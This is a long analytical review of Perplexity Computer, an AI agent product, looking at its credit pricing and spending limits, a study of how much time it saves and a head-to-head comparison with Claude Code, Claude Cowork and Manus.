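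Users also gained a way to add missing connectors themselves. Moore had complained that she couldn't do this through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking AI models to other software. Tech Jack Solutions describes a later option that allows it, so a company can connect an internal tool without waiting for Perplexity to support it, though the company is responsible for making sure the connection works.

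The best later evidence comes from a daily task. In *How I Am Testing Perplexity Computer Without Replacing Claude Code*, Wyndo had Computer collect statistics each morning on the previous day's posts on Substack, a newsletter platform, and enter them in a Google spreadsheet. The task had worked for a few weeks, and Wyndo no longer updated the sheet by hand. Each run cost about 200 credits with GPT-5.5.

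Wyndo's request was very precise. It named the columns, limited each run to five posts and required Computer to check for an existing row before adding one, to avoid duplicates. It also covered the most likely failure, which was that Computer couldn't see a post's view count because Substack shows it only to the author. In that case, Computer had to write "Owner login required" in the cell and continue, so that the spreadsheet would show the failed login and Computer wouldn't keep trying to log in.

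The spreadsheet connector worked, but Substack still needed a logged-in browser. Wyndo used Comet, Perplexity's browser, on a computer that had to stay on. That weakens one of the main arguments for a cloud agent, that the user can shut the laptop. Jiakai gave Computer a simpler job that didn't depend on a private statistics page: checking a page of job announcements every hour and sending new ones through Telegram.

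Wyndo kept using Claude Code to analyse the numbers because it already had access to the newsletter's files and using Computer would have cost more. For work on files and code repositories, Wyndo still preferred Claude Code or Codex.

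## What tasks cost and whether users could predict it

A Max or Pro subscription gives access to Computer, and its work uses credits. Max includes 10,000 credits a month, and anyone who needs more has to buy them. Until November 2026, Pro subscribers had to buy all their credits once a sign-up bonus ran out. Ordinary Perplexity searches don't use credits.

Perplexity deducts bonus credits first, then the monthly allowance, then purchased credits. Unused allowance expires at the end of the billing month, but purchased credits last until the user has gone a year without using Computer. A new Max subscriber with a bonus of 35,000 credits had to use all of it before drawing on the first month's 10,000, and both expired after about a month. The generous bonus made the first month a poor guide to the second, when the available credits fell from 45,000 to 10,000.

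### What a credit costs

Perplexity charged $1 for 100 credits in September 2026. The rate was the same in June, when Karo gave a price of $5 for 500 credits and Perplexity stated the rate in its guide for business administrators.

The price of credits in February and March is less certain. Karo's guide to saving credits, from 13 March, doesn't give one. She wrote that Moore's faulty installation cost $200 in credits, but the 10,000 credits spent on broken builds would cost only $100 at the later rate. Karo was probably counting everything Moore spent over the two days, though credits may have cost twice as much in March. Dollar figures for the earliest tests are therefore converted at the later rate, which probably applied then too.

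The 10,000 monthly credits in a Max plan are worth $100 at one cent each, half the price of the subscription. A Pro subscriber who buys the same number pays $120 in total, $80 less than Max, and the gap stays at $80 if both buy more. After the first month, credits alone are therefore never a reason to choose Max. The extra $80 pays for the rest of the plan, including unlimited Pro searches and higher spending limits. In the first month, Max's bonus is worth $310 more than Pro's, but only to someone who can use the 31,000 extra credits within 30 days.

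Karo estimated that a light user, with a few research runs a week, would need 1,500 to 2,500 credits a month, which would cost $35 to $45 on Pro, including the subscription. But many people expected the subscription to cover the work. In May, one Pro subscriber was puzzled to find that the new Mac version came with the plan but wouldn't run unless they paid more.

### Perplexity's ranges

Perplexity sorts tasks into four sizes and gives a typical range of credits for each. The last two columns show what a task of each size costs at one cent per credit and how many such tasks a Max subscriber's monthly allowance covers.

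| Size | Perplexity's example | Credits per task | Cost per task | Tasks in 10,000 credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Summarise an earnings call and highlight the risks | 100 to 350 | $1 to $3.50 | 28 to 100 |
| Complex | Report on competitors' prices and features | 350 to 950 | $3.50 to $9.50 | 10 to 28 |
| Heavy | Branded pitch deck with market size and financials | 875 to 2,275 | $8.75 to $22.75 | 4 to 11 |
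| Mega | Analytics dashboard with competitor data and a summary | 2,400 to 9,800 | $24 to $98 | 1 to 4 |

If each pitch deck used the most credits in the heavy range, four a month would fit into the allowance and leave 900 credits for everything else. A single mega task could use almost the whole allowance. Companies on the Enterprise Pro plan get only 500 credits a month for each user, fewer than any heavy task uses.

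The same help page puts light tasks at about 15 to 70 credits, which doesn't overlap with the table's range of 100 to 350. At the lower rate, a month's credits would cover at least 142 light tasks instead of 28 to 100. Perplexity may have had smaller jobs in mind for the lower range, such as a single quick question, but it calls both kinds "light."

The ranges also fit poorly with some of the reported tests. Ahmed's dashboard of ten speech-to-text companies sounds much like the mega example, but it used 400 to 500 credits, about a fifth of the mega range's minimum. Moore's broken builds and the Reddit user's 280,000-line program both exceeded the range's maximum. These tests date from March, when Computer used a different orchestrator, and Perplexity warns that its figures are examples, not guarantees. Even so, the table isn't much help for budgeting, because users have to guess which row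 applies and the top of a range can be up to four times the bottom.

Perplexity didn't publish a table of cost ranges for the first few months. Karo complained in March that the company had published no clear guidance on the cost of a task. In June, Perplexity still told ordinary subscribers only that the number of credits depended on a task's complexity and the resources it needed. The ranges appeared on the page some time between June and September.

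### What users measured

Without official figures, Karo ran small jobs, which she called calibration prompts, to see how many credits they used. A simple summary used 37 credits, a request for product ideas 44 and a research task with browsing 61. Writing a text description of an image had used 31. She also checked how many credits her past conversations had used, and arrived at a rule of thumb of under 40 credits for a simple task, 50 to 70 for research and more than 100 for a reusable automation.

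These figures are useful for small jobs, and they fit Perplexity's lower range for light tasks. But Karo gave only one result for each prompt, so they don't show how much the cost changes when someone runs the same prompt again. They also give little information about large jobs, which must have used most of her own credits. She used 45,000 credits, worth $450 at the later rate, in less than a month and then bought more. At 61 credits each, 45,000 would have covered more than 700 research tasks. Two of the automations she built used far more credits than she expected, even though by then she knew the product better than almost any other reviewer.

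Wyndo's tests in *How I Am Testing Perplexity Computer Without Replacing Claude Code* give a better idea of what regular use costs. The daily spreadsheet job used about 200 credits a run, and a morning brief on AI news used 200 to 300. Computer prepared the brief in four roles, which involved finding the news, judging whether readers would care, looking for an angle suitable for a short post, and combining the results into ten suggestions. Wyndo also had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro separately compare OpenClaw with Hermes Agent, another agent framework, and had Computer set out where they disagreed. That used about 300 credits, but it was for a one-off decision.

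The spreadsheet job uses 200 credits ($2) a run, so running it daily uses 6,000 credits over a 30-day month. That is 60 percent of a Max subscriber's allowance, and it would cost a Pro subscriber $60. Each run records at most five posts, so every row in the spreadsheet costs at least 40 cents. Running the morning brief daily as well would bring the total to between 12,000 and 15,000 credits, so even a Max subscriber would have to buy $20 to $50 of credits a month to run these two fairly modest routines.

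Wyndo thought that switching from GPT-5.5 to Sonnet 4.6 would cut the cost of the spreadsheet job by 30 to 50 percent, to between 3,000 and 4,200 credits a month. Copying numbers into the right cells is a good candidate for a cheaper model because it takes little judgement and mistakes are easy to spot.

Another early user of the Mac version reported spending $20 on two simple tasks. If each used 1,000 credits, both would fall in Perplexity's heavy range. The user didn't describe the tasks, which may have been simple to request but a lot of work to carry out, like sorting a downloads folder that holds thousands of files.

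### High prices and unknown prices

Users who complained about credits often meant both that Computer cost too much for what it did and that they couldn't find out the price until they had paid.

Wyndo called Computer "quite an expensive platform to use" but could predict the cost of the spreadsheet job. After a few weeks, Wyndo knew what a run would cost and could decide each month whether the numbers were worth $60.

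Karo's website audit shows the opposite problem. Even in a long conversation it cost at most $3.20, which few people on a $200 plan would mind paying. But someone who planned 50 audits based on the 40-credit price in a new conversation would have expected to use 2,000 credits and could have used 16,000.

A one-third price cut would have helped Wyndo, but Karo's problem was predicting what the audit would cost. A firm quote before each task would have solved that, though it would not have saved Wyndo any money. Most of Perplexity's changes during 2026 addressed uncertainty by letting users limit or watch their spending, but none set a fixed price for a task.

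Karo was sympathetic, pointing out that Computer handles such varied tasks that a predictable price is hard to design. A fixed price for a pitch deck would have to cover both decks that Computer finishes at the first attempt and decks it has to rebuild several times, so people with easy requests would subsidize people with difficult ones.

### Why the cost of a task varies so much

Karo blamed vague requests for part of her spending. An instruction such as "make this better" leaves Computer to decide how much to do, so it may search, write and design more than the user wanted. Her explanation is plausible, but she didn't publish a comparison of vague and precise requests for the same job, so the size of the effect is unknown. Precise requests can also be expensive, as Wyndo's carefully specified spreadsheet job was.

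Repeated failures can cost far more, as happened with Moore's website. Users can't budget for this cost because it depends on how many attempts Computer makes before it succeeds or someone stops it.

Among the causes of high credit use, long conversations have the best figures. In *Save Credits in Perplexity Computer*, Karo (2026) recommended starting a new conversation for any job that doesn't depend on earlier messages. When a job did depend on them, she split it in two. To make graphics for an article, for example, she first had Computer analyse the text and plan three images, which took 8 to 12 messages and about 150 credits. She saved the plan as a file, opened a new conversation and had Computer draw the images from it for another 50 credits. She estimated that doing everything in one conversation would have cost 350 to 500 credits, because Computer would have reread the whole discussion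 while drawing.

This method moves some work to the user. The new conversation contains only what is in the file, so if the plan doesn't mention, for example, that the user rejected a colour, that colour can come back in the images.

Karo listed seven techniques that she said had together cut her use by more than half without changing what she produced. They included scripts for some jobs she had previously done by conversation, and cheaper ways to run recurring automations. The saving is believable, because rereading does add to the cost and her example alone saves at least 43 percent. But she started from a month in which she had deliberately pushed Computer to its limits. Her use would probably have fallen the next month anyway, so the techniques may not account for the whole reduction.

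Cost also depends on the model. In August, Perplexity reported that Grok 4.6 and Claude Fable 5 had the same score on WANDR, a benchmark it uses to compare models, but cost $7.58 and $20.30 per task respectively. Those are benchmark costs, not subscribers' bills, but they show that equally good results can differ in cost by a factor of almost three. Perplexity may also change the model for users who accept the default. That same month, it made a new model, GPT-5.6 Luna, the main one for scheduled automations, so Wyndo's measurements with GPT-5.5 may no longer hold.

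Sometimes Perplexity changed what it charged for, which users could not have predicted by writing prompts more carefully. *Perplexity just gave paying Comet subscribers another huge reason to abandon the browser* (Cubbins, 2026) reported in September that browser control in Comet now required Computer credits. Pro subscribers complained that they were already paying.

### Spending limits

Automatic refills are off by default. A subscriber who turns them on chooses how much to buy each time and sets a monthly maximum. Refills start when the balance falls below 500 credits on Pro or 2,500 on Max. Max accounts also have an adjustable monthly cap on all credit purchases, set to $200 by default. With the default cap, a Max subscriber pays at most $400 a month, including the subscription.

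Accounts differ on whether the cap existed at launch. In November, Karo wrote that a spending cap "would have been most welcome in February", which implies that there wasn't one. But her article of 13 March listed monthly caps among Computer's protections, along with refills that were off by default and tasks that paused at the limit. *Perplexity Computer Cost* (2026), a pricing guide published a week later, also describes a monthly cap. Karo's March account deserves more weight because she wrote it while watching her own credits run down. The cap was therefore in place within about two weeks of launch, and her later remark is probably a slip of memory. Moore's $200 bill from early March would also fit a $200 cap, though she may have rounded the figure. Perplexity later raised the maximum cap users could set, from $2,000 in June to $5,000 by September.

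A cap on purchases limits what a subscriber spends, but a run of failures like Moore's can still use up the whole monthly allowance before the subscriber buys anything. The cap also covers a whole month, so one bad task can use up the month's limit on purchases.

Perplexity's help page says that a task started before the credits run out keeps running until it finishes and can push the balance below zero, although the same page also says that active tasks pause when credits run out and resume once there are more. Perplexity says it doesn't charge extra for a negative balance, but deducts the shortfall from the next month's credit allowance. It may invoice companies for a negative balance.

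### Plans, counters and effort settings

Releasebot's *Perplexity Release Notes* (2026) dates most of the later changes. On 27 March, Perplexity added a running total of the credits a task had used. Before that, users could work out the cost from the drop in their balance, which is how Karo measured her prompts. The new counter made this easier, but it showed only credits already spent, and only to users who were watching it.

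The same update let users choose, when a conversation grew too long, between keeping the full text and continuing from a cheaper summary. In November, Perplexity moved the summarising into the background and reported that this cut credits per turn by 7 percent. That saving is small compared with the fivefold to eightfold difference Karo found between a new conversation and a long one.

Plan previews, added on 4 May, come closest to answering the complaint about unknown prices. Users can cut parts of the plan before any sub-agents start. In *Perplexity Computer in May 2026*, Karo welcomed this as an answer to the ugliest early complaint, that credits disappeared before anyone could step in. But Perplexity announced the preview as a way to review the approach and scope, and didn't mention an estimated price. The preview helps users avoid asking for too much by accident, because they can see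 that a plan to research 40 companies is bigger than a plan to research ten, but they can't tell from it whether a software installation will fail halfway through.

In July, Perplexity let users change the orchestrator in the middle of a task, so they could use a strong model for difficult reasoning and a cheaper one for revisions. The effort settings it added in September simplified a similar choice. The user picks a level, and Perplexity selects the model and how much it should reason, unless the user picks Custom and decides both. Someone who wants invoices copied into a spreadsheet no longer has to know which of 20 models is cheapest. But the settings still don't show a price, and a user who chooses Light for a job that needs more effort may have to pay to run it again.

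In September, Perplexity released a version that runs entirely on some Windows and Linux PCs and uses no credits for local work. It needs an Nvidia graphics card with at least 24 gigabytes of memory, so anyone who doesn't already own the hardware would face a large, known expense instead of an uncertain bill.

From 9 November, paid Pro plans included some Computer use each week. This should help occasional users most, since they can try a task without buying credits first and lose only part of the week's allowance if it goes badly. On 12 November, after all these changes, Karo still gave Computer her lowest score for predictable costs.

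### What Perplexity refunds

In June, Perplexity described credits as non-refundable and listed no exception for failed tasks. By September it had published more generous rules. If a fault on Perplexity's side, such as a crashed tool, a sandbox error or a network failure, stops a task from finishing, Perplexity restores the credits, usually within minutes. Users can also report a fault to support by sending the task's URL. Perplexity refunds purchases the user didn't authorise and reverses accidental upgrades to Max reported within 24 hours. Buyers in the European Union, Britain and Turkey may be able to return unused credits within 14 days, and those in Brazil and South Korea within seven.

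Perplexity doesn't refund tasks that finish with a poor result, or that run as designed but cost more than the user expected. It also doesn't refund the credits already used when a user stops a task partway. Stopping a task that has gone wrong still makes sense, because it saves the credits the rest of the task would have used.

Perplexity contradicts itself about what happens to bought credits when a user cancels. In one place it says the credits stay in the account for up to a year, and in another it says users lose all their credits when the subscription ends. Until Perplexity corrects this, it is safer to use bought credits before cancelling.

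Ahmed's search for fast-growing software companies would clearly not qualify for a refund under these rules, because Computer finished the task, even though it wrongly returned the companies with the most employees. Moore's website is a harder case. The installation failed in Perplexity's sandbox, which sounds like Perplexity's fault, but Computer kept producing builds, so Perplexity could argue that each step had run as designed. Moore had the logs to support a claim, but a beginner might not have thought to read them.

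## Whether handing work to it saved time

Perplexity's best-known claim about saving time is its estimate that Computer did 3.25 years of work for the company's staff in four weeks and saved $1.6 million. The company published the estimate on 11 March 2026, two weeks after the launch, and named McKinsey, Harvard, MIT and Boston Consulting Group among the sources of its benchmarks. PYMNTS's *Perplexity’s Computer for Enterprise Completed 3.25 Years of Work in Four Weeks* repeated the figures and the institutions' names but did not describe the method.

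At least half of those four weeks must have come before the public launch. According to VentureBeat (2026), Computer began as a bot in Perplexity's own Slack, so the staff in the study worked alongside the people who built it. Unlike ordinary subscribers, the staff could get help from those people when something broke.

### What 3.25 years of work comes to

If all these figures describe the same work, each of the roughly 16,000 queries in the estimate saved about $100. The time saved per query depends on what Perplexity meant by a year:

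| Meaning of "a year" | Hours in 3.25 years | Time saved per query | Implied cost of an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every hour of the calendar (8,760) | 28,470 | 107 minutes | $56 |
| A full-time job (2,080 hours) | 6,760 | 25 minutes | $237 |

A year of work usually means a year in a full-time job, which would put the cost at $492,000 a year. The rate would be $56 an hour, which is plausible for an office worker, only if the year included every night and weekend, and nobody works those hours. Perplexity may have used the fees of outside consultants, since some of its benchmarks came from consultancies. Those fees would be a fair measure of the saving on work it would otherwise have sent to consultants, but they would greatly overstate the saving on work that a junior employee would have done or that nobody would have done.

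On a programmers' forum, a commenter who had worked on similar estimates explained how they can go wrong. Someone asks employees how long each part of a job takes, adds up the answers, and multiplies the total by how often the job comes up and by an average salary. Employees tend to overestimate, and dividing the job into more parts gives them more chances to do so. For example, if an employee adds five minutes to each of twelve ten-minute steps, the estimate for a two-hour job becomes three hours.

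The commenter was guessing at Perplexity's method. The company cited outside benchmarks, so it may not have asked employees for estimates. But benchmarks have a similar problem, because someone has to decide which queries count as, say, a full market report. Another commenter pointed out that people usually make slides for a particular event, such as a customer meeting, and that making slides faster doesn't produce more meetings. Slides that nobody needed could still have added to Perplexity's total. A more generous commenter thought the figures were probably far too high but of a plausible order of magnitude.

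In one of two examples he gave VentureBeat, Dmitry Shevelenko, Perplexity's head of business, estimated that a briefing document used about 15 cents of computing and would have taken a chief of staff five hours. But subscribers pay in credits, and Wyndo's morning brief on AI news cost $2 to $3. That is still far less than five hours' pay, so the saving depends mostly on whether the five-hour estimate is right and how long someone spends checking the briefing.

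Shevelenko had also asked Computer what share of its users had bought extra credits. He can't write database queries, and he thought one of Perplexity's data scientists would have taken a few hours to reply. Computer gave him an analysis within a minute. This saved him hours of waiting, but the data scientist might have needed only ten minutes to do the work. Someone with a deadline may care more about the wait, but an estimate of labour saved should include only the data scientist's working time. A data scientist would also have been much more likely than Shevelenko to notice if Computer had counted the wrong users.

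### The same request to Search and to Computer

The June study by Yang and colleagues is much better evidence because they described their method and used customers' own requests. Its data cover the 90 days from 27 February to 27 May. But as the marketing news site PPC Land (2026) pointed out, three of the four authors work for Perplexity, so they had an interest in the result. The first author, Jeremy Yang, works at Harvard.

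The study compares Computer with Search, Perplexity's older service, which answers questions but leaves the user to make the spreadsheet or slides. People send quick questions to Search and long jobs to Computer, so comparing the two products' averages would be misleading. The researchers therefore looked for people who had started a session in each product with almost the same request. They used 10,000 pairs of requests, from 8,357 people, with a cosine similarity above 0.99. Cosine similarity measures how closely two texts match after software has turned each into a list of numbers, and its maximum is 1.

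PPC Land criticized much of the study but called this design sound. The design removes differences between users and most differences between tasks. However, people often repeat a request because the first answer disappointed them. If most of these users tried Search first, the pairs would contain unusually many tasks that Search does badly, and Computer would look better than it should.

The main results mix measurements with estimates:

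| Result | Search | Computer | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average machine work per session | 33 seconds | 26 minutes | Measured |
| Sessions that paused for the user | 0.8% | 38% | Measured |
| Sessions the user stopped | 3.4% | 3.7% | Measured |
| Queries followed by a sign of dissatisfaction | 2.9% | 1.3% | Inferred from the user's next message |
| Average time to complete the task, with a human | 269 minutes | 36 minutes | Largely estimated |
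| Average cost of the task, with a human | Baseline | 94% lower | Estimated |

### How much Computer did by itself

Yang and colleagues defined autonomy as how much work a product does with little human intervention, and they measured it mainly by how long the machine worked in a session. Computer worked 48 times as long as Search on average and about 40 times as long at the median, so a few extremely long sessions can't explain the gap.

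More autonomous work isn't always better, because a slow agent works longer than a fast one to produce the same file. Moore's broken website builds would also have counted as a lot of autonomous work, even though they got her no closer to a website.

Ahmed reported that Computer never asked him a clarifying question during a week of tests, but in the study it paused to ask an open one in 16.9 percent of sessions. Chance could easily explain his experience. If each session has a 16.9 percent chance of a question, someone who runs ten sessions has about a 16 percent chance of never getting one. Computer paused for approval more often, in 24.2 percent of sessions. Those pauses protect users from unwanted actions but don't show that Computer has understood the request.

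Users stopped Computer about as rarely as they stopped Search, although Computer ran far longer. The researchers took this as a sign that people trusted Computer to finish. But some users had probably gone off to do something else, which is part of the appeal of an agent that works in the background, and so wouldn't have been there to stop a run that was going wrong.

Only 7.9 percent of the Computer sessions used a connector, though those that did made 15 connector calls on average. Most of this work didn't need the hundreds of connectors that Perplexity advertised heavily. The matched pairs may understate connector use, because a request that someone also sends to Search is less likely to involve an e-mail account or a company database.

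The researchers judged quality by what users did next. A user who repeated the request, corrected the answer or reported an error counted as dissatisfied. Computer's dissatisfaction rate was 55 percent lower than Search's, a difference of only 1.6 percentage points. As PPC Land noted, someone who accepts a polished file with mistakes counts as satisfied. A user who gives up without replying also counts as satisfied. The result is decent evidence that users liked what they got, but little evidence of whether the work was correct.

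### Where the 269 minutes come from

The researchers couldn't observe how long each task would have taken a person with Search, so they estimated it from what Computer did. They divided Computer's tools into those that find information, which Search can also do, and those that carry out a step, which a Search user would have to do by hand. They estimated how long an experienced person would need for each manual step, and converted that time into money using American wage statistics for each field of work.

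The 36 minutes for Computer appear to combine 26 minutes of measured machine work with 10 minutes that the researchers assumed for human supervision. The study therefore doesn't measure how long people spent writing requests and checking results, which matters most to a subscriber who wants to save time. If the 10-minute assumption is right, people save more of their own time than the reported 87 percent, because they can do something else while Computer works. If supervision takes two hours instead, they save about 149 minutes per task, down from about 259.

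The estimate of how long a person would take also relies on Computer having worked efficiently. If Computer takes 60 steps to do something a person could do in 20, the estimate includes human time for all 60 unless the researchers removed the unnecessary ones. A wasteful run would then appear to save more time than an efficient one.

The researchers made two other estimates that partly address this problem. In one, a language model read the requests and estimated how long a skilled professional would need to do the remaining work by hand after getting answers from Search, with similar results. Because the model worked from the requests, Computer's wasted steps couldn't inflate its estimates, but they were still guesses. For the other, the researchers interviewed 25 active users, who reported working 5 to 300 times faster than before. These users were comparing Computer, from memory, with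 many different ways of working, and the sample didn't include people who had tried it and given up.

The researchers also tested how wrong their assumptions could be before the time saving disappeared. Computer would still save time if they had overestimated the human steps by a factor of seven, or if supervision took 240 minutes instead of 10. In the least favourable field, the limits were a factor of five and 110 minutes. The cost advantage would survive even larger errors. The 15 to 20 minutes that Ahmed recommended for reviewing a complex result is well within these limits.

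But each reported margin changes only one assumption. If the estimate for Search with a human was three times too high and supervising Computer took an hour, the task would take about 90 minutes with Search and 86 with Computer. The person would still save half an hour of their own time, but that is far less than the saving in the headline figures. Yang advised reading the results as "approximate orders of magnitude", which is much less precise than 87 percent.

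The study estimated time savings against Search, a baseline Yang called conservative because a person with Search already works faster than one with no AI. That is fair for someone who has never used an agent. But in programming, where the estimated time fell from 596 minutes to 48, the comparison is with a person who looks things up in Search and then writes the code by hand. Many programmers already had a coding agent in 2026, and for them the relevant saving would be the difference between that agent and Computer. The study doesn't estimate that difference because it includes no competing products.

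The data also end when the user leaves Perplexity, so a session looks like a success even if the user then spends an hour correcting the downloaded spreadsheet in Excel. Independent research suggests that such corrections can take substantial time. PPC Land cites a Carnegie Mellon and Stanford study from November 2025 that compared 48 workers with four agent systems on 16 tasks. The agents were much faster, but their work was significantly worse, and automation could slow people's work by 17.7 percent once the researchers counted the time spent on checking. The study predates Computer and agents have improved since, so the 17.7 percent doesn't apply directly, but the study does show that a fast agent can slow its user down.

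### When delegation pays

Yang and colleagues explain the saving as a trade-off. Handing a task to an agent takes more of the user's time at the start and the end, because they have to describe the job carefully and then check a result they didn't make, but each step in between takes much less. Users therefore save the least time on short tasks, which can even take longer.

This can be written as a simple formula. Let *S* be the minutes it takes to question Search, and *h* the minutes each later step takes by hand. With Computer, let *C* be the minutes needed to write the request and review the result as a whole, and *m* the minutes of attention each step still requires. For a task with *n* steps, the person spends *S* + *nh* minutes with Search and *C* + *nm* with Computer. The two are equal when

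*n* = (*C* − *S*) ÷ (*h* − *m*)

The numbers in this example are invented. With Search, asking the question takes 3 minutes and doing each step by hand takes 5. With Computer, writing the request and reviewing the result take 27 minutes, and checking takes 1 more minute per step. The two take equal time at (27 − 3) ÷ (5 − 1), or 6 steps. A 4-step task takes 23 minutes with Search and 31 with Computer, so delegating it wastes 8 minutes. A 20-step task takes 103 minutes with Search and 47 with Computer, so delegating it saves 56.

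If one result in four is useless and the person has to do the whole job with Search, the break-even point rises from 6 steps to 9, and the average saving on the 20-step task falls from 56 minutes to about 30. If the person's time is worth $30 an hour, those 30 minutes are worth $15. The task is then worth delegating only if it uses fewer than about 1,500 credits, not counting the price of the subscription.

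The time needed to check each step has a particularly large effect on the break-even point. In the version where every result is usable, raising the checking time from 1 minute per step to 4.5 moves the break-even point from 6 steps to 48. If checking a step takes as long as doing it by hand, Computer never saves time, however long the task is.

Checking research can easily use up much of the time saved by handing it over. To check a competitor's price, a person has to open the right page and find the price, which is most of the work of looking it up. An app like Karo's callout maker is much quicker to check than to build, because faults show on the screen. *Research with AI Agents* (2026), a review of agents in scientific work, similarly concludes that gains are greatest when people can define the expected behaviour in advance and test it automatically.

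Users seem to like Computer best for research, which the formula suggests can be one of the harder kinds of work to save time on. Both can be true if users check only a few facts and trust the rest, in which case they save time mostly by accepting a less reliable result.

Handing over a repeated task is more likely to save time, since the user writes the request only once. Wyndo's daily spreadsheet job costs $60 a month. If entering the numbers by hand took five minutes a day (an invented figure), the job would save two and a half hours a month, at $24 an hour. Many professionals would accept that price, though any time spent checking the spreadsheet would raise it.

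### Work that people would otherwise have skipped

The formula assumes that the person would have done the task anyway. Yang and colleagues found that this may often be untrue. In a sample of 5,000 Computer queries, 23 percent included a kind of work that the user had never attempted in Search. With a looser definition of new work, the figure was 41 percent. Also, 59 percent of Computer queries fell outside the user's main occupation, compared with 50 percent of Search queries.

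A shop owner who has Computer make a financial model, and who would never have made one alone, has spent perhaps half an hour to get something new and hasn't saved any time. The result may be worth far more than time saved on routine work, but it is a new benefit, so counting the eight hours an analyst would have needed as time saved is a mistake. Perplexity's $1.6 million figure could include work of this kind.

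Yang suggests that agents let people take on tasks that take a lot of work to produce but are fairly easy to verify. A poster or a simple app fits that description, but someone who couldn't have built the financial model may not notice a wrong formula in it. In the study, Computer queries needed substantial expertise in 2.40 fields on average, compared with 1.74 for Search, so users were more likely to need knowledge they didn't have.

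### What use and revenue show

Yang and colleagues classified a random sample of 100,000 Computer queries and found that people mostly used Computer for research and producing finished files, across many fields of work. Marketing and sales was the third-largest subject area, at 7.6 percent of queries. The main uses fit the reviewers' view that Computer is best at research and office files, although Perplexity was already known for research and would have attracted people who wanted help with it.

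Computer's query count grew faster than Search's over the 90 days. Fast growth is easier for a new product, and Perplexity opened Computer to Pro subscribers about two weeks into the period. Everyone in the data was an early user, and many were paying enthusiasts who were still experimenting.

People who adopted Computer also began to use Search more than similar people who hadn't. The researchers attribute this to Computer freeing up time for other, shorter tasks. But some of the extra searches might have been checks on what Computer had written, which would take up some of the time it saved. The total number of searches doesn't show which kind they were.

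Revenue also seems to have grown quickly, though the available figures are estimates. VentureBeat reported that Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, put Perplexity's annualized revenue (a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year) at about $148 million in mid-2025. Perplexity itself projected $656 million by the end of 2026. Sacra's *Perplexity* estimates $454 million for March 2026. *Perplexity Computer vs Claude Cowork* (Asplund, 2026) gives Sacra's April estimate as $500 million and attributes a 50 percent jump in March alone to the launch of Computer.

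If these estimates are roughly right, many people wanted Computer enough to pay for it. But part of the increase may have come from changes in what the company charged for. Asplund notes that Perplexity had cut the number of searches on the Pro plan, which pushed heavy users towards Max, and had added credits on top of subscriptions.

Charging by use also makes revenue a poor measure of quality. A task that succeeds on the first attempt uses fewer credits than the same task after ten failures, so an unreliable agent can earn more per job, at least until customers leave. The March figures came too early to show whether customers would leave, because people who joined at launch could use their bonus credits until late March before deciding whether Computer was worth the normal rate.

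## How it did against Claude Code, Claude Cowork and Manus

Subscribers who had used up their bonus credits could pay the normal rate for Computer or switch to an agent from a company that makes its own models. Perplexity argued against switching on the grounds that no single company's models are best at everything. According to VentureBeat, its executives said at the launch briefing that a marketing team would generally do better with Gemini and an engineering team with Claude. Srinivas told Goldman that the orchestration is the product and the model is a tool. He also compared Computer to a team whose members have different strengths.

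Sceptics think the model makers' own agents do the same work just as well for less money, and that these companies will keep the advantage because they own the models. Claude Code and Claude Cowork both come with a $20 Claude subscription. Perplexity depends on models from companies that sell competing agents and could restrict its access. Srinivas wasn't worried. He told Goldman that Anthropic and Google had sent congratulations on the launch, and that Perplexity would adapt if access changed.

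Perplexity's switch from Claude to GPT-5.5 in May showed that it could change its main supplier. But a commenter on Karo Zieminski's newsletter pointed out that a prompt written to suit Claude Opus 4.7 may stop working after the switch, and that people who aren't developers won't know why.

### The same two prompts for four agents

The most detailed comparison is *Perplexity Computer vs Claude Code vs Cowork vs Manus*, from the newsletter AI Blew My Mind. The first prompt asked for a report on 409 Eastern Parkway in New York. The report had to list five to eight similar properties sold within a mile in the past year, cover zoning, price trends, schools, walkability and risks such as flooding, and give a source for every figure. Computer produced a PDF. The other three produced other file types, which the writer then asked them to convert.

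The second prompt was to build and publish a web app that writes a personal briefing on AI news. The user enters an industry, a job and some current priorities, and the app returns up to ten news items, each with a link, an explanation of why it matters to that user and a suggested next step. The writer then entered the same details in all four apps.

Four AI models (GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4) ranked the anonymous results separately, and a "chairman" model combined their rankings into a verdict.

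| Agent | Property report: cost | Rank | News app: cost | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 901 credits ($9.01) | 1 | 396 credits ($3.96) | 1 |
| Claude Code | Unknown | 2 | Unknown | 3 |
| Claude Cowork | Unknown | 3 | Unknown | 2 |
| Manus 1.6 Lite | 112 credits ($0.56) | 4 | 93 credits ($0.47) | 4 |

The table prices Computer's credits at one cent each. The writer priced them at two cents, apparently by dividing the $200 subscription by its 10,000 credits, which put the two runs at about $18 and $8. Even at one cent, Computer's report cost 16 times as much as Manus's, and its app 8 times as much. Claude shows subscribers only the percentage of their usage limit they have used, so the writer couldn't work out the cost of the Claude runs. The writer also didn't report how long any run took.

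The judges liked the detail in Computer's property report and its links to primary sources. They also said only Computer gave the correct zoning code, R6A. Claude Code gave a wrong code and too little detail about comparable sales. Cowork lost credit for qualifying its zoning answer with "likely". That seems harsh, because readers who see "likely" at least know to check the answer, and Claude Code ranked higher despite its error. Manus included irrelevant material about a marine terminal.

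Computer won the news task because its items were current and came from sources the judges considered reliable. Manus returned generic news with broken links. The writer thought the apps built by Claude Code and Cowork both looked better than Computer's, and that Claude Code's was the better of the two. But Claude Code ranked below Cowork because of what the judges called a "catastrophic hallucination" involving dates in 2026. The Claude apps needed the writer's own API keys, which let a program use a paid online service, while Computer and Manus ran their apps on their own platforms without requiring keys.

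Although Computer won both tasks, the writer recommended Claude to anyone who could pay for only one service, since one subscription covers two agents that can handle most everyday work. The writer uses both services and suggested adding Perplexity when accuracy matters more than cost. The writer has the more expensive Claude Max plan, so the test doesn't show how much of this work the $20 plan would cover.

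### How far to trust the ranking

The writer describes one run of each agent on each task. If all four agents were equally good, Computer would still have a one in 16 chance of winning both tasks. The writer agreed with the judges about the property report, which supports the result, but another run could have produced a different mistake about the zoning.

The order of the results may also have affected the rankings. In the news task, the writer gave the judges the results in the same order as in the article (Computer, Cowork, Claude Code, Manus), and the judges ranked them in that order. This could easily be a coincidence, since Manus's broken links are a good reason to put it last, but language models can favour an answer because of its position. Shuffling the results for each judge would have controlled for this.

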